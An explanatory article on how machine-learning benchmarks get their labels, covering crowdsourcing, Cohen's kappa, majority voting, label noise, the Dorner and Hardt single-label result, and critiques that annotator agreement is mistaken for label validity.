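# Data quantity, annotator agreement and label validity in machine-learning benchmarks

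## How benchmarks get their labels, and what reliability and validity mean

A machine-learning benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models on a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, deciding whether an online comment is abusive, or answering an exam question. Each example has a label, which is its recorded answer, such as "terrier" for a photograph or "abusive" for a comment. The usual score is the share of examples on which a model's answer matches the label. People who test language models often speak of an answer key instead of labels, because the key may include tests, such as checking whether a program gives the right output, as well as fixed answers.

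Builders of large datasets commonly pay annotators a small sum per item, have several of them label the same item, and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Critics argue that this focus on size and agreement has drawn attention away from whether the labels are right, and that label errors bias the models trained on them. Others reply that large, imperfect datasets still work well for comparing models. Some researchers doubt that many of these tasks have a single right label.

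### Training sets and test sets

Builders normally split a benchmark's data into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels in the training set. Researchers then run the trained model on the test set, whose examples were not used in training, and report the score. They keep the sets separate because a model can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones. A wrong label in the training set pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while a wrong label in the test set causes a correct answer to be marked as an error.

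The arrangement took hold in the 1980s. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes an early case from speech recognition. Funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence after too many broken promises, and Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed to win them back with stricter evaluation on shared data. The programme produced TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 spoken sentences from 630 speakers, which was released on CD-ROM in 1988, already divided into training and test sets.

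How a benchmark's builders split the data into training and test examples affects what a score means. The US standards institute NIST published a set of handwritten digits in which Census Bureau employees wrote the training examples and high-school students wrote the test examples. The test therefore measured how well a model read new digits written by people from a different population. The researchers who used this material to build MNIST, for years the standard benchmark for reading digits, mixed the two groups before splitting them again.

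### From raw items to labels

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes the usual labelling process, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers in North America. All ten had labelled data themselves, and nine had managed others doing it. A team first chooses and prepares the raw items, and even small choices at this stage affect the result. For example, one interviewee wanted crowdworkers, people hired for small tasks through an online platform, to rate how clear websites' terms of service were. Stripping out the formatting code would make the text easier to read, but it would also remove the bold type and font sizes that might have made the terms clear.

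Next the team writes instructions that define each label, and picks annotators. These may be experts, crowdworkers or, increasingly, AI models. The interviewees considered experts the best choice but could rarely afford them. In their experience, AI models made fewer errors than people did, but the models' errors were harder to explain. The team then collects labels, usually several per item, and checks their quality. Finally, it decides what to publish, often the majority vote (the label most annotators chose).

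One of the interviews shows how a concern for agreement can change the design of an annotation task. A team labelling gender stereotyping in trial transcripts could not agree whether to count an exchange broken up by interruptions once or three times. They chose to label longer stretches of text because this would raise agreement. A remark that a lawyer made three times then counted only once, so the team lost part of what it had set out to count. The interviewee pointed out that repetition changes a remark's effect on a listener.

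### Crowdsourcing from 2005 to 2026

Until the mid-2000s, large labelling projects relied mostly on volunteers or on trained experts, who were very expensive. The ESP Game of 2004 turned image labelling into a game that people played for fun. Amazon opened a paid alternative, Mechanical Turk, in late 2005. Kauffman, who relied on the platform for a living, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 people eventually signed up and that the work was typically underpaid. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) puts the going rate at a few cents per task.

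An employer, or "requester", posted a short form, set the fee, and chose how many different accounts should fill it in. This made it easy to get several independent opinions on the same item, which had once been a luxury. The requester could limit the job to workers who had passed a small test or whose earlier work had been approved, and could accept or reject each submission afterwards.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested the quality of those opinions on five language tasks that already had expert labels. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82. When rating the emotions in news headlines, a single worker agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, but the average of four workers did about as well as one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, but even ten did not match an expert on fear. In another task, workers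 chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages, and the majority of ten differed from the experts' label only once. In that case the experts had wrongly labeled the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose the correct meaning.

These results rightly did a lot to justify crowdsourcing. But Snow and colleagues could count errors only because experts had already labelled the same items. Their paper already listed several projects that had used Mechanical Turk without such a comparison. People who buy new labels normally have no expert labels to compare them with. About 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries labelled the ImageNet image collection, which was far too large for experts to label as well.

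Amazon Mechanical Turk shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), after news of the closure broke in August. From the same day, two other Amazon labelling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, could no longer send work to Mechanical Turk's workers. Analysts attribute the closure to workers moving to competing labelling companies such as Scale AI and Mercor.

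### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Ground truth is the correct value that a label is meant to record. It may be unknown or disputed. Harvey and colleagues observe that a team with the ground truth for every item would not need annotators. Because teams usually lack it, they use substitutes. They may ask experts for "gold" labels on a small sample, but more often they measure inter-rater reliability, or agreement, which is how consistently different annotators give the same label to the same example. Agreement is practical because anyone can calculate it once two people have labelled the same items.

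The plain percentage of matching labels flatters annotators when one label is much more common than the other. If two people each mark five comments in a hundred as abusive, choosing them at random, they will still agree on about 90 of the hundred. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the standard formula:

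κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Take an invented case. Two annotators, A and B, read the same 100 comments, and each marks 30 of them abusive.

| | B: abusive | B: not abusive | Total |
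|---|---|---|---|
| A: abusive | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| A: not abusive | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 26 + 66 = 92 comments, so p_o = 0.92. By chance, both would say "abusive" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and "not abusive" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so p_e = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.34 / 0.42 ≈ 0.81.

By convention, this is an excellent result. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) list the traditional bands, in which values below 0.4 are poor, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 and above almost perfect. They also warn against applying the bands mechanically, and changing the example shows one reason. If abuse were rarer, and A and B each marked only five comments, with one in common, the two would still agree on 92 of the 100, but p_e would be 0.905 and kappa would drop to 0.16.

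Suppose a careful reader who knows the people involved examines the 26 comments that both annotators in the first pair marked abusive, and finds that only 12 are. The other 14 are friends swearing at each other in fun, and the annotators marked them because the instructions told them to flag obscenities. More than half of the agreed positives are wrong, but kappa is still 0.81 because its formula doesn't include the correct answers.

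### What a majority vote does

One way to reduce labeling errors is to ask several annotators the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and three annotators answer it independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). The majority therefore has an 89.6% chance of being right, compared with 80% for a single annotator.

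By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right. If three annotators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further.

| Annotators voting | Majority right if each is right 80% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
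|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% |

Annotators rarely do worse than a coin toss on a two-way question over a whole dataset, but they could plausibly do so on one kind of item. For example, annotators who judge most comments well may still misread friendly swearing more than half the time. Collecting more votes per comment would then improve the labels on most comments and worsen them on friendly swearing, while average accuracy went up.

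The calculation also assumes that the annotators err independently. If all three make the same mistakes, their majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

Majority voting can also produce accurate labels from annotators who often disagree. Two independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, will give matching labels on 68% of items. If the two answers are equally common, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.36, in the "poor" band. Yet the majority vote of five such annotators would be right 94% of the time. A team that rejected every dataset with a kappa below 0.4 would reject this one but keep the earlier example with the swearing friends.

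### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well a label or score captures what it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) takes a shorter version from political science, in which reliability is "can it be repeated?" and validity is "is it right?". The concept that a label or benchmark is meant to measure, such as toxicity or reasoning, is called a construct. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from things they can observe, and the inference may be wrong.

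A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, compares a mercury thermometer whose readings vary by 0.1°C with an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and it would still be more reliable if its maker had printed the scale two degrees too high, although every reading would then be wrong.

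When people assign labels that are consistent but wrong, the cause is usually a poor definition of what they are labelling. Thomas and colleagues give the example of annotators who label "student engagement" in classroom recordings by whether pupils raise their hands. The annotators can agree almost perfectly, but a model trained on their labels will miss every pupil who is engaged but quiet.

Reliability depends not only on agreement between annotators but also on whether the same annotator would give the same label on another day, which researchers rarely check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported how consistent individual annotators were with themselves. This measure would be useful because an annotator who contradicts her own earlier labels is probably guessing or tired, whereas two annotators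 who are each consistent but disagree with each other may have read the instructions differently or hold different values.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how reliability bears on validity. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, treat reliability as a prerequisite, because annotators who agree consistently presumably understand the guidelines in the same way, and without that there is little hope of showing that the labels capture anything. This is sound for individual annotators' labels, since if two people give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. It does not hold for combined labels, which can be accurate when the individual ones are not, as the example of the five voters above shows. Nobody in this literature argues that high agreement logically implies validity, and people who still infer one from the other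 do so out of habit.

### Four stages of measurement

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from political science that divides measurement into four stages. Its example is measuring how much demeaning text a language model produces.

1. Define the concept ("systematization"). "Demeaning" could mean many things, so the researchers choose particular social groups, such as women or people with disabilities, and name the patterns of language that count, for instance comparing a group to an animal or a disease.
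2. Turn the definition into an instrument ("operationalization"). They decide who will do the labelling, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, run a pilot, and fix a rule for adding up the counts.
3. Apply the instrument ("application"). They draw a sample of the model's outputs and label it.
4. Question the results ("interrogation"). They ask whether the numbers mean what they are supposed to mean. A colleague might notice, say, that the chosen patterns leave out common slurs.

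Keeping the stages separate helps to locate a fault. In the swearing example, the annotators did their job properly at the third stage, so retraining them would achieve nothing. The fault lay in the instructions, or earlier, in a definition of abuse that didn't distinguish insults from banter. Wallach and colleagues add that writing a definition down lets people outside machine learning dispute it, which they can hardly do when it is only implicit in a scoring procedure.

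How to handle disagreement also depends on its cause. Harvey and colleagues separate annotators' errors in following instructions from ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the case, and from impossibility, where the item contains too little information, as with a blurred photograph that better guidelines cannot fix. They also distinguish subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs, and identity, where the wrong kind of annotator did the work, as when an AI model fills in a survey of human preferences. One study they cite found that some managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which does not fix a badly written question.

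The four stages also apply to labels made without annotators. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The models are meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they are trained on records of what each patient's care cost. The records may be accurate, but Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected. Correcting the cost records would not have helped, because the mistake was using cost to measure need.

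### Random error, systematic error and bias

The health-care case is an instance of systematic label error, in which wrong labels follow a pattern. Random label errors follow no pattern that a model could learn. Jacobs and Wallach explain the distinction with measurements of a person's height, each of which equals the true height plus an error. If the errors come from an unsteady ruler, some measurements fall above the true height and some below, and the average of many measurements approaches the true height. The errors in heights that people report on dating websites are systematic. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million such reports gives a very precise figure that is too high, and more so for men.

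Training can cancel out random error in labels, much as averaging does. Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators who followed the same underlying rule but applied it so erratically that their kappa with each other was only 0.16. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached a kappa of about 0.35 with them because it had learned the rule without the noise. The simulation favored the model, which had the right form for the rule and all the information the annotators used. The model lost its advantage when the researchers withheld enough of that information. If the annotators had shared a mistaken rule, the model would have learned that rule instead.

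The word "bias" has two meanings in this debate. Data bias is a systematic departure of a dataset's contents or labels from what they are meant to represent. Model bias is a systematic error in a trained model's outputs, often larger for one group of people than for another. A dataset can be biased even if every label is correct. For example, perfect transcripts would not have corrected the imbalance among TIMIT's 630 speakers. Of these, 578 were white and 70% were male, since the recordings came mainly from employees of one company, Texas Instruments. *Datasets* notes that early speech recognisers showed marked racial and demographic biases, but this is a correlation across a whole field and does not show that TIMIT caused them.

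Differences in accuracy between groups also don't always go in the direction one would expect. The same chapter describes Adult, a dataset of nearly 50,000 records from the 1994 US census, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A standard model is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost everyone in those two groups earned less than $50,000, so a model can score well on them by predicting a low income for nearly everyone, including the few who earned more.

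## The view that more examples matter more than cleaner labels

Researchers who favour large datasets accept that many of the labels are wrong. They argue that a model can learn correct answers from a great many unreliable labels, and that a test set with unreliable labels can still show which of two models is better. Both claims depend on the errors being mostly random.

### The record of large datasets

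The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, sets out the current form of this view in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). Part of the case rests on the history of ImageNet, a collection of images labelled by crowdworkers. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying these images, which set off the "deep learning revolution", according to Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Researchers kept using ImageNet to measure progress in image recognition for most of the following decade.

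The argument went further with language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that companies scraped whatever they could find on the internet, and that the models' predictions improved steadily as the data, the models and the computing power grew together.

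Benchmarks have also become the usual way to justify a new method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase, the "iron rule" of machine learning, for the practice of accepting a new algorithm mostly because it beats the best previous score. Its example from outside computer science is the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared for predicting protein structures. The prize is better evidence for benchmarks than for cheap labels, because the correct structures came from laboratory experiments.

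Large datasets with flawed labels have been good enough for a great deal of progress. That history can't establish how much better the same models would have been with the same number of cleaner labels, which would require an experiment that varies only the labels.

### Training on mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on three image datasets. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more examples with labels picked at random. They then tested the networks on images whose labels they had not changed.

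"Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise" reports training networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with up to 100 random labels for every correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest ratio about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with about 10 if all had been random. The best network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

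Networks can tolerate random labels because training adjusts them in small steps, each averaged over a batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels point the same way and add up. Larger batches made the networks more tolerant, which fits this explanation. The effect resembles a majority vote across many similar images instead of across several annotators of one image, and like such a vote, it works only if the correct label is the most common one.

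Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels that were concentrated in particular classes, so that a 4, say, would often be labelled 9. For every correctly labelled digit, they added 20 with unreliable labels, some of which were right by chance. Accuracy hardly changed until the most frequent wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one.

With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the correct label stays the most common as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. In the hardest MNIST test, about 89% of the labels were wrong, just under the ten-class limit. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, at any error rate below the limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows.

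Networks need more data to tolerate more label noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled examples when each came with ten randomly labelled ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty, so the whole training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues also report that, for a training set of a given size, clean labels always did better than noisy ones. Their results therefore favour quantity where extra examples are much cheaper than reliable labels, as is usual with material from the web. Web data may also reduce accuracy less than the noise in their main tests did, because many of its bad examples don't belong to any of the classes. When they added such pictures to CIFAR-10 with random labels, accuracy fell only about half as far.

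The wrong labels in these experiments could depend on an image's class but on nothing else about the image. Real annotators' errors can depend on other features. If annotators tend to mark harmless comments in one dialect as abusive, the wrong label may be the most common one for those comments, and a model trained on a larger dataset collected in the same way would learn the mistake more thoroughly. Single labels can also fail without such a pattern. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) constructs cases, using simple linear models, where no amount of singly labelled data leads to the right answer but combined labels do.

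Rolnick and colleagues also cautioned that researchers still need experts to check the test set, however noisy the training data. Hardt's work challenges that advice for benchmarks whose purpose is to rank models.

### Rankings as the main product

In his essay, Hardt defends benchmarks but concedes their critics' charges, including that researchers exploit quirks of the data, that datasets reinforce social biases, and that the people who label them see little of the profit. "All of this is true," he writes. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because statisticians prescribed locking the test set away, and practitioners put it on the internet for everyone to reuse.

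Hardt tries to explain why benchmarks worked anyway. He argues that accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models largely does. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, which appears in more than 15,000 papers, mostly did well on ImageNet, and models that did well on ImageNet did well elsewhere, including on ImageNot, a noisy dataset built to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. In the book he credits the stability of rankings mostly to the habits of the research community, such as always having to beat the previous best result, and less to statistical method.

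If a benchmark's purpose is to rank models, an error that lowers every model's score by a similar amount does little harm, because it leaves their order largely unchanged.

Hardt doesn't claim that the same stability holds for today's language models. These models have trained on much of the internet, and a weaker model may score higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from a range of tasks, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. He sees researchers running out of ways to test models that now outperform the people who would mark their answers.

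### Why one label per item can be enough

Suppose a team can afford k labels and wants to know which of two models is better at a yes-or-no task. If it collects m labels for each item and takes the majority, it can label n = k/m items. Benchmark builders commonly use three or more labels per item, and often collect more per item for the test set than for the training set. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024, revised April 2026) proved that for a large enough budget, and under conditions described below, the team is most likely to pick the better model by collecting one label per item (m = 1) rather than several.

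Call the better model b and the worse one w. For each item in the test set, Dorner and Hardt define a gap variable G:

- G = 1 if b's answer matches the test label and w's does not
- G = −1 if w's answer matches and b's does not
- G = 0 if the two models give the same answer

The sum of G over the test set is the number of items by which b outscores w. If the sum is positive, the team picks the right model.

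Items on which the models agree add nothing to the sum, whatever their labels. Any money spent on getting those labels right is wasted for this purpose, and the team can't avoid it because it doesn't know in advance which models it will compare. When the models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. A correct label gives the point to that model and a wrong label gives it to the other. If every label is correct with probability q, the average value of G is therefore

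(2q − 1) × (b's true lead in accuracy)

The average measured lead equals the true lead when the labels are perfect and is zero when they are coin tosses. Between these extremes, wrong labels shrink the lead but don't reverse it.

If each label is right with probability q = 0.8, the lead of right labels over wrong ones, 2q − 1, is 0.6 with one label per item. A majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the lead to 0.792, or 1.32 times as much. But voting also leaves the team with a third as many items. The random fluctuation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so having three times as many items helps as much as multiplying the lead by √3, or about 1.73. The extra items therefore help more than the votes, and this holds for other values of q too, because voting multiplies the lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5.

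In an invented example, b is right on 85% of items and w on 80%, their errors are independent, and the team can collect 1,500 labels. The last column uses the normal approximation.

| Labels per item | Items | Test labels correct | Average measured lead | Chance that b scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 80.0% | 3.0 points | 98.4% |
| 3 | 500 | 89.6% | 4.0 points | 94.6% |
| 5 | 300 | 94.2% | 4.4 points | 91.5% |

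Voting brings the measured lead closer to the true lead of five points but makes the wrong verdict more likely. Even with 500 perfect labels for its money, the team would find b ahead about 97.9% of the time, slightly less often than with 1,500 labels of which a fifth are wrong.

Separating models with similar scores takes many more test items. According to Hardt's book, the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference in scores, so separating two models one point apart takes about 25 times as many items as separating two that are five points apart. The leading models on a mature benchmark often differ by a point or less, and a small test set can't separate them however carefully experts have labelled it. This is a large part of the appeal of adding more examples.

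### From intuition to proof

The comparison of 1.32 with 1.73 is only a guide. Behind it is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that puts a ceiling on the chance that an average lands far from its expected value. Here the chance that b fails to outscore w is at most

e^(−n × (average of G)² / 2)

Dorner and Hardt show that the upper bound on the probability is lower with single labels for every m above 1. But this doesn't guarantee that the probability itself is lower, since it may be close to the bound in one case and far below it in the other.

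The proof uses Cramér's theorem instead, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks as the sample grows. If G is 1 with probability x, −1 with probability y and 0 with probability z, then each additional item eventually multiplies that chance by about 2√(xy) + z. In the example, three more labels cut the chance by about 0.47% if the team uses them on three new items, and by about 0.27% if it uses them on one item and takes a vote. These small reductions compound over hundreds of items.

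Dorner and Hardt show that single labels always have the better rate. They start from labels that are pure coin tosses, where both designs are useless, and prove that the advantage of single labels grows steadily as q rises. They use a longer argument to extend this to models whose errors are related to each other and to the annotators' errors.

The same rate determines how many models one test set can compare. The risk that some rival outscores the best model by luck grows only in proportion to the number of rivals, while each rival's chance of doing so falls exponentially with the number of items. In Dorner and Hardt's illustration, the team has 1,500 single labels that are 75% accurate, the best model is 85% accurate, and its rivals are 75% accurate. Cramér's theorem then guarantees at least a 95% chance of finding the best of about 17 models, whereas Hoeffding's inequality is too loose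 to guarantee that chance even for two.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem covers only binary labels, such as yes or no. With more classes, a wrong label may match neither model's answer, and three annotators may give three different answers. Dorner and Hardt leave that case open. Binary labels are still common. For example, companies training language models use judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better.

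The budget counts only the cost of labels, so the comparison holds only if unlabelled items are almost free. That is reasonable for comments from a website but not for medical scans, where each new item may require another patient. In the example above, collecting three labels per item is the better use of money once obtaining an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once.

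The purpose must also be to rank the models, because noisy labels distort their scores. With labels that are 80% accurate, the models in the example would score about 71% and 68% on average, although their true accuracies are 85% and 80%. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic models might need only the ranking, but it would need better labels to know how many patients the chosen model would misdiagnose.

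The case for single labels requires that annotators' errors on an item be independent draws from the same pool and that each label be more likely right than wrong. Some items can be harder than others. This usually strengthens the case, since voting barely improves the labels on items that nearly everyone gets right or that split annotators almost evenly. However, if difficulty varies much more among the items that only w gets right than among those that only b gets right, voting may improve the labels that favour w less than those that favour b, which could make it worth paying for.

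The proof guarantees the result only for large budgets and gives no simple figure for how large. To check smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt computed the outcome for almost five billion combinations of settings, with three to eleven votes per item and test sets starting from a single item. Wherever their conditions held, voting never came out ahead by more than about one part in a trillion, a difference they attribute to rounding. They conjecture that the result holds for every budget.

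They did not analyse adaptive schemes, such as collecting a third label only when the first two disagree. In the example, this would use an average of 2.32 labels per item and give b about a 96.7% chance of scoring higher, which is better than taking three votes on every item but not better than using single labels.

### When more data strengthens the wrong verdict

The remaining condition, and the one most likely to cause problems, is that labels must be at least as accurate on the items only b gets right as on the items only w gets right.

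Suppose b alone is right on 6% of items and w alone on 4%, so that b is two points better. Suppose also that the labels are 60% accurate on the items that only b gets right and 90% accurate on those that only w gets right. The average of G is then

(2 × 0.6 − 1) × 0.06 − (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 0.04 = 0.2 × 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.04 = −0.02

On average, the worse model scores two points higher. With a test set of 100 items, the better model would still come out ahead by luck about 20% of the time. With 500 items this falls to about 7%, and with 5,000 it almost never happens, so the extra data makes the team more certain that the worse model is better.

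Dorner and Hardt point out that voting can help here, because enough votes bring both groups of labels close to perfect accuracy. In this example, the average is still −0.02 with three labels per item, and it doesn't turn positive until the team buys 23.

The condition could fail if w had trained on part of the test set and memorised its wrong labels. Otherwise Dorner and Hardt expect it to hold, because a better model's errors should fall mainly on hard items, where annotators also err. In their example, one model fails only on the hardest tenth of items and another guesses, so every item that only the guesser gets right is a hard one with an unreliable label. They also found that single labels did better than voting in two-thirds of the computed settings that broke the condition, but those settings were points on a grid, so the share doesn't show how common they are among real models.

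The argument for more examples over cleaner labels is persuasive when people and models struggle with the same items. It is weaker when one model outperforms another because it handles cases that confuse annotators, such as irony or slang they don't know. The labels are then worst on the items where the better model has its advantage. As models become better than the people who label their test sets, it is harder to assume that both struggle with the same items.

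### What the theorem counts as correct

Dorner and Hardt state explicitly that, in their proof, the correct label for an item is the one that a majority of the whole pool of annotators would choose. Asking one annotator and taking a vote among a few are both ways of estimating that label. The theorem establishes how to spend money on the estimate, and it assumes that the benchmark should reward the majority's answer.

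In the earlier example of friends who swear at each other in fun, suppose that 60% of annotators would mark such a comment as abusive. "Abusive" is then the correct label by definition. A model that recognises the joke loses a point, and a larger test set will more reliably rank it below a model that does not. The theorem's conditions all hold here, and the ranking correctly identifies which model better matches the annotators, but that model may be worse at detecting abuse.

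Hardt's group overstates the result when it describes noisy labels as "not a problem for reliable benchmarking" on the Max Planck Institute's page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The description is fair when errors scatter around the answer a benchmark is meant to reward, but the theorem doesn't show that benchmarks stay reliable when most annotators make the same error.

Dorner and Hardt advise builders to first collect several labels for each of a small sample of items, to find out where the task is ambiguous and how the annotators' identities affect their answers. Builders should then change the instructions and the choice of annotators until the typical answer reflects the intended task, sending certain items to people with relevant expertise if necessary. They should only then spend the rest of the budget on one label per item.

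## The view that size and agreement have displaced validity

Dorner and Hardt advise benchmark builders to decide what a label means before buying labels in bulk. Critics of current practice argue that machine-learning researchers have little incentive to follow that advice. They say researchers judge a dataset by its size and by how well its annotators agree, and seldom ask whether the labels capture the concept they are named after.

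### The argument in five steps

No single paper contains the whole argument. Put together from several, it runs like this:

1. Anyone can count examples or calculate agreement, and both numbers are easy to publish.
2. Checking validity costs more, because a team must first define the concept and then find evidence from outside the labels.
3. Researchers earn more credit for new models, large datasets and high agreement than for careful work on data.
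4. Teams therefore tend to stop checking once agreement is high, and they miss the errors that their annotators share.
5. Models trained on the labels learn those errors, and benchmarks that use the labels reward models for repeating them.

In *Data and its (dis)contents* (2021), Paullada, Raji and colleagues report that when methods needing far more data took over in the 2010s, researchers came to see skilled annotation as too slow and expensive. They collected material from the web instead and relied more on crowdworkers. One data scientist summed up the attitude as "if it is available to us, we ingest it." Paullada and colleagues add that crowdwork platforms treat annotators as interchangeable, although labelling usually takes interpretation. A manager who thinks of annotators this way will naturally attribute disagreement to error and take agreement as a sign that the labels are correct.

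Some of the evidence on incentives comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), which is based on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for purposes such as detecting cancer or landslides. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when small specks of dust appeared on the images. The interviewees knew that data quality mattered, but people in their field regard data work as routine and admire those who build models.

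Sambasivan and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through professional networks and personal contacts, so the 92% doesn't show how common cascades are in general. A cascade also need not involve a wrong label. In the eye-disease case, the training labels may all have been right, but the images were unlike those the models would be used on.

Shared errors can also go undetected when the finished model is tested. Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists often treat a concept and its measurement as the same thing, and mostly judge a model by how well it predicts unseen data. But these data normally come from the same collection as the training data, with labels made in the same way. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) point out in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* that this makes systematic errors in the labels hard to find.

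They give the example of a paper claiming that a model could tell criminals from other people by their faces. The photographs of criminals were mugshots, and the rest came from a professional networking site. People generally smile in profile photographs but not in mugshots, so two critics, Bergstrom and West, argued that the model had learned to detect smiles. Measuring annotator agreement would not have revealed such a flaw, because any number of annotators would have agreed on which photographs were mugshots.

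The most direct evidence about agreement comes from Harvey and colleagues' interviews with ten researchers, seven of whom calculated it. Four acknowledged that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but the interviewees felt they often needed a high figure before other people would accept their labels. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. These researchers understood the limits of agreement and pursued it because reviewers expected it, so explaining the statistics to them would change little.

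### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues held their interviews because the publications they had read rarely explained how teams made their decisions. They also turn the criticism into practical advice, listing five sources of bad labels and remedies for each. The table applies these to an invented project that labels online comments as abusive or not.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
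| Error | A tired annotator marks every comment containing "kill", including "this song kills me" | Retrain annotators, give them feedback, or remove the careless ones |
| Ambiguity | Nobody has said whether to mark a comment that quotes an insult in order to condemn it | Improve the instructions or redefine the labels |
| Impossibility | "You would say that" appears without the comment it answers | Prepare the data again, here by adding the earlier comment, or drop the item |
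| Subjectivity | Annotators differ over whether a joke about religion is abusive | Improve the instructions or redefine the labels |
| Identity | The team wants to know what teenagers find abusive, but an AI model did the labelling | Exclude annotators from outside the intended group |

A team that looks only at agreement can't tell valid labels from shared mistakes, so it may not notice a problem. Agreement will be excellent if every annotator mislabels "this song kills me" in the same way, or if the team runs the same AI model three times.

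Harvey and colleagues suggest two cheap ways to find the source of disagreement. A team can let annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which distinguishes a missing comment from a vague instruction. It can also ask the same annotators to relabel some items after a delay, which is meant to distinguish vague instructions from differences in values. Relabelling is less dependable, because an annotator may stick to one reading of a vague instruction. Few interviewees had tried it, and one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

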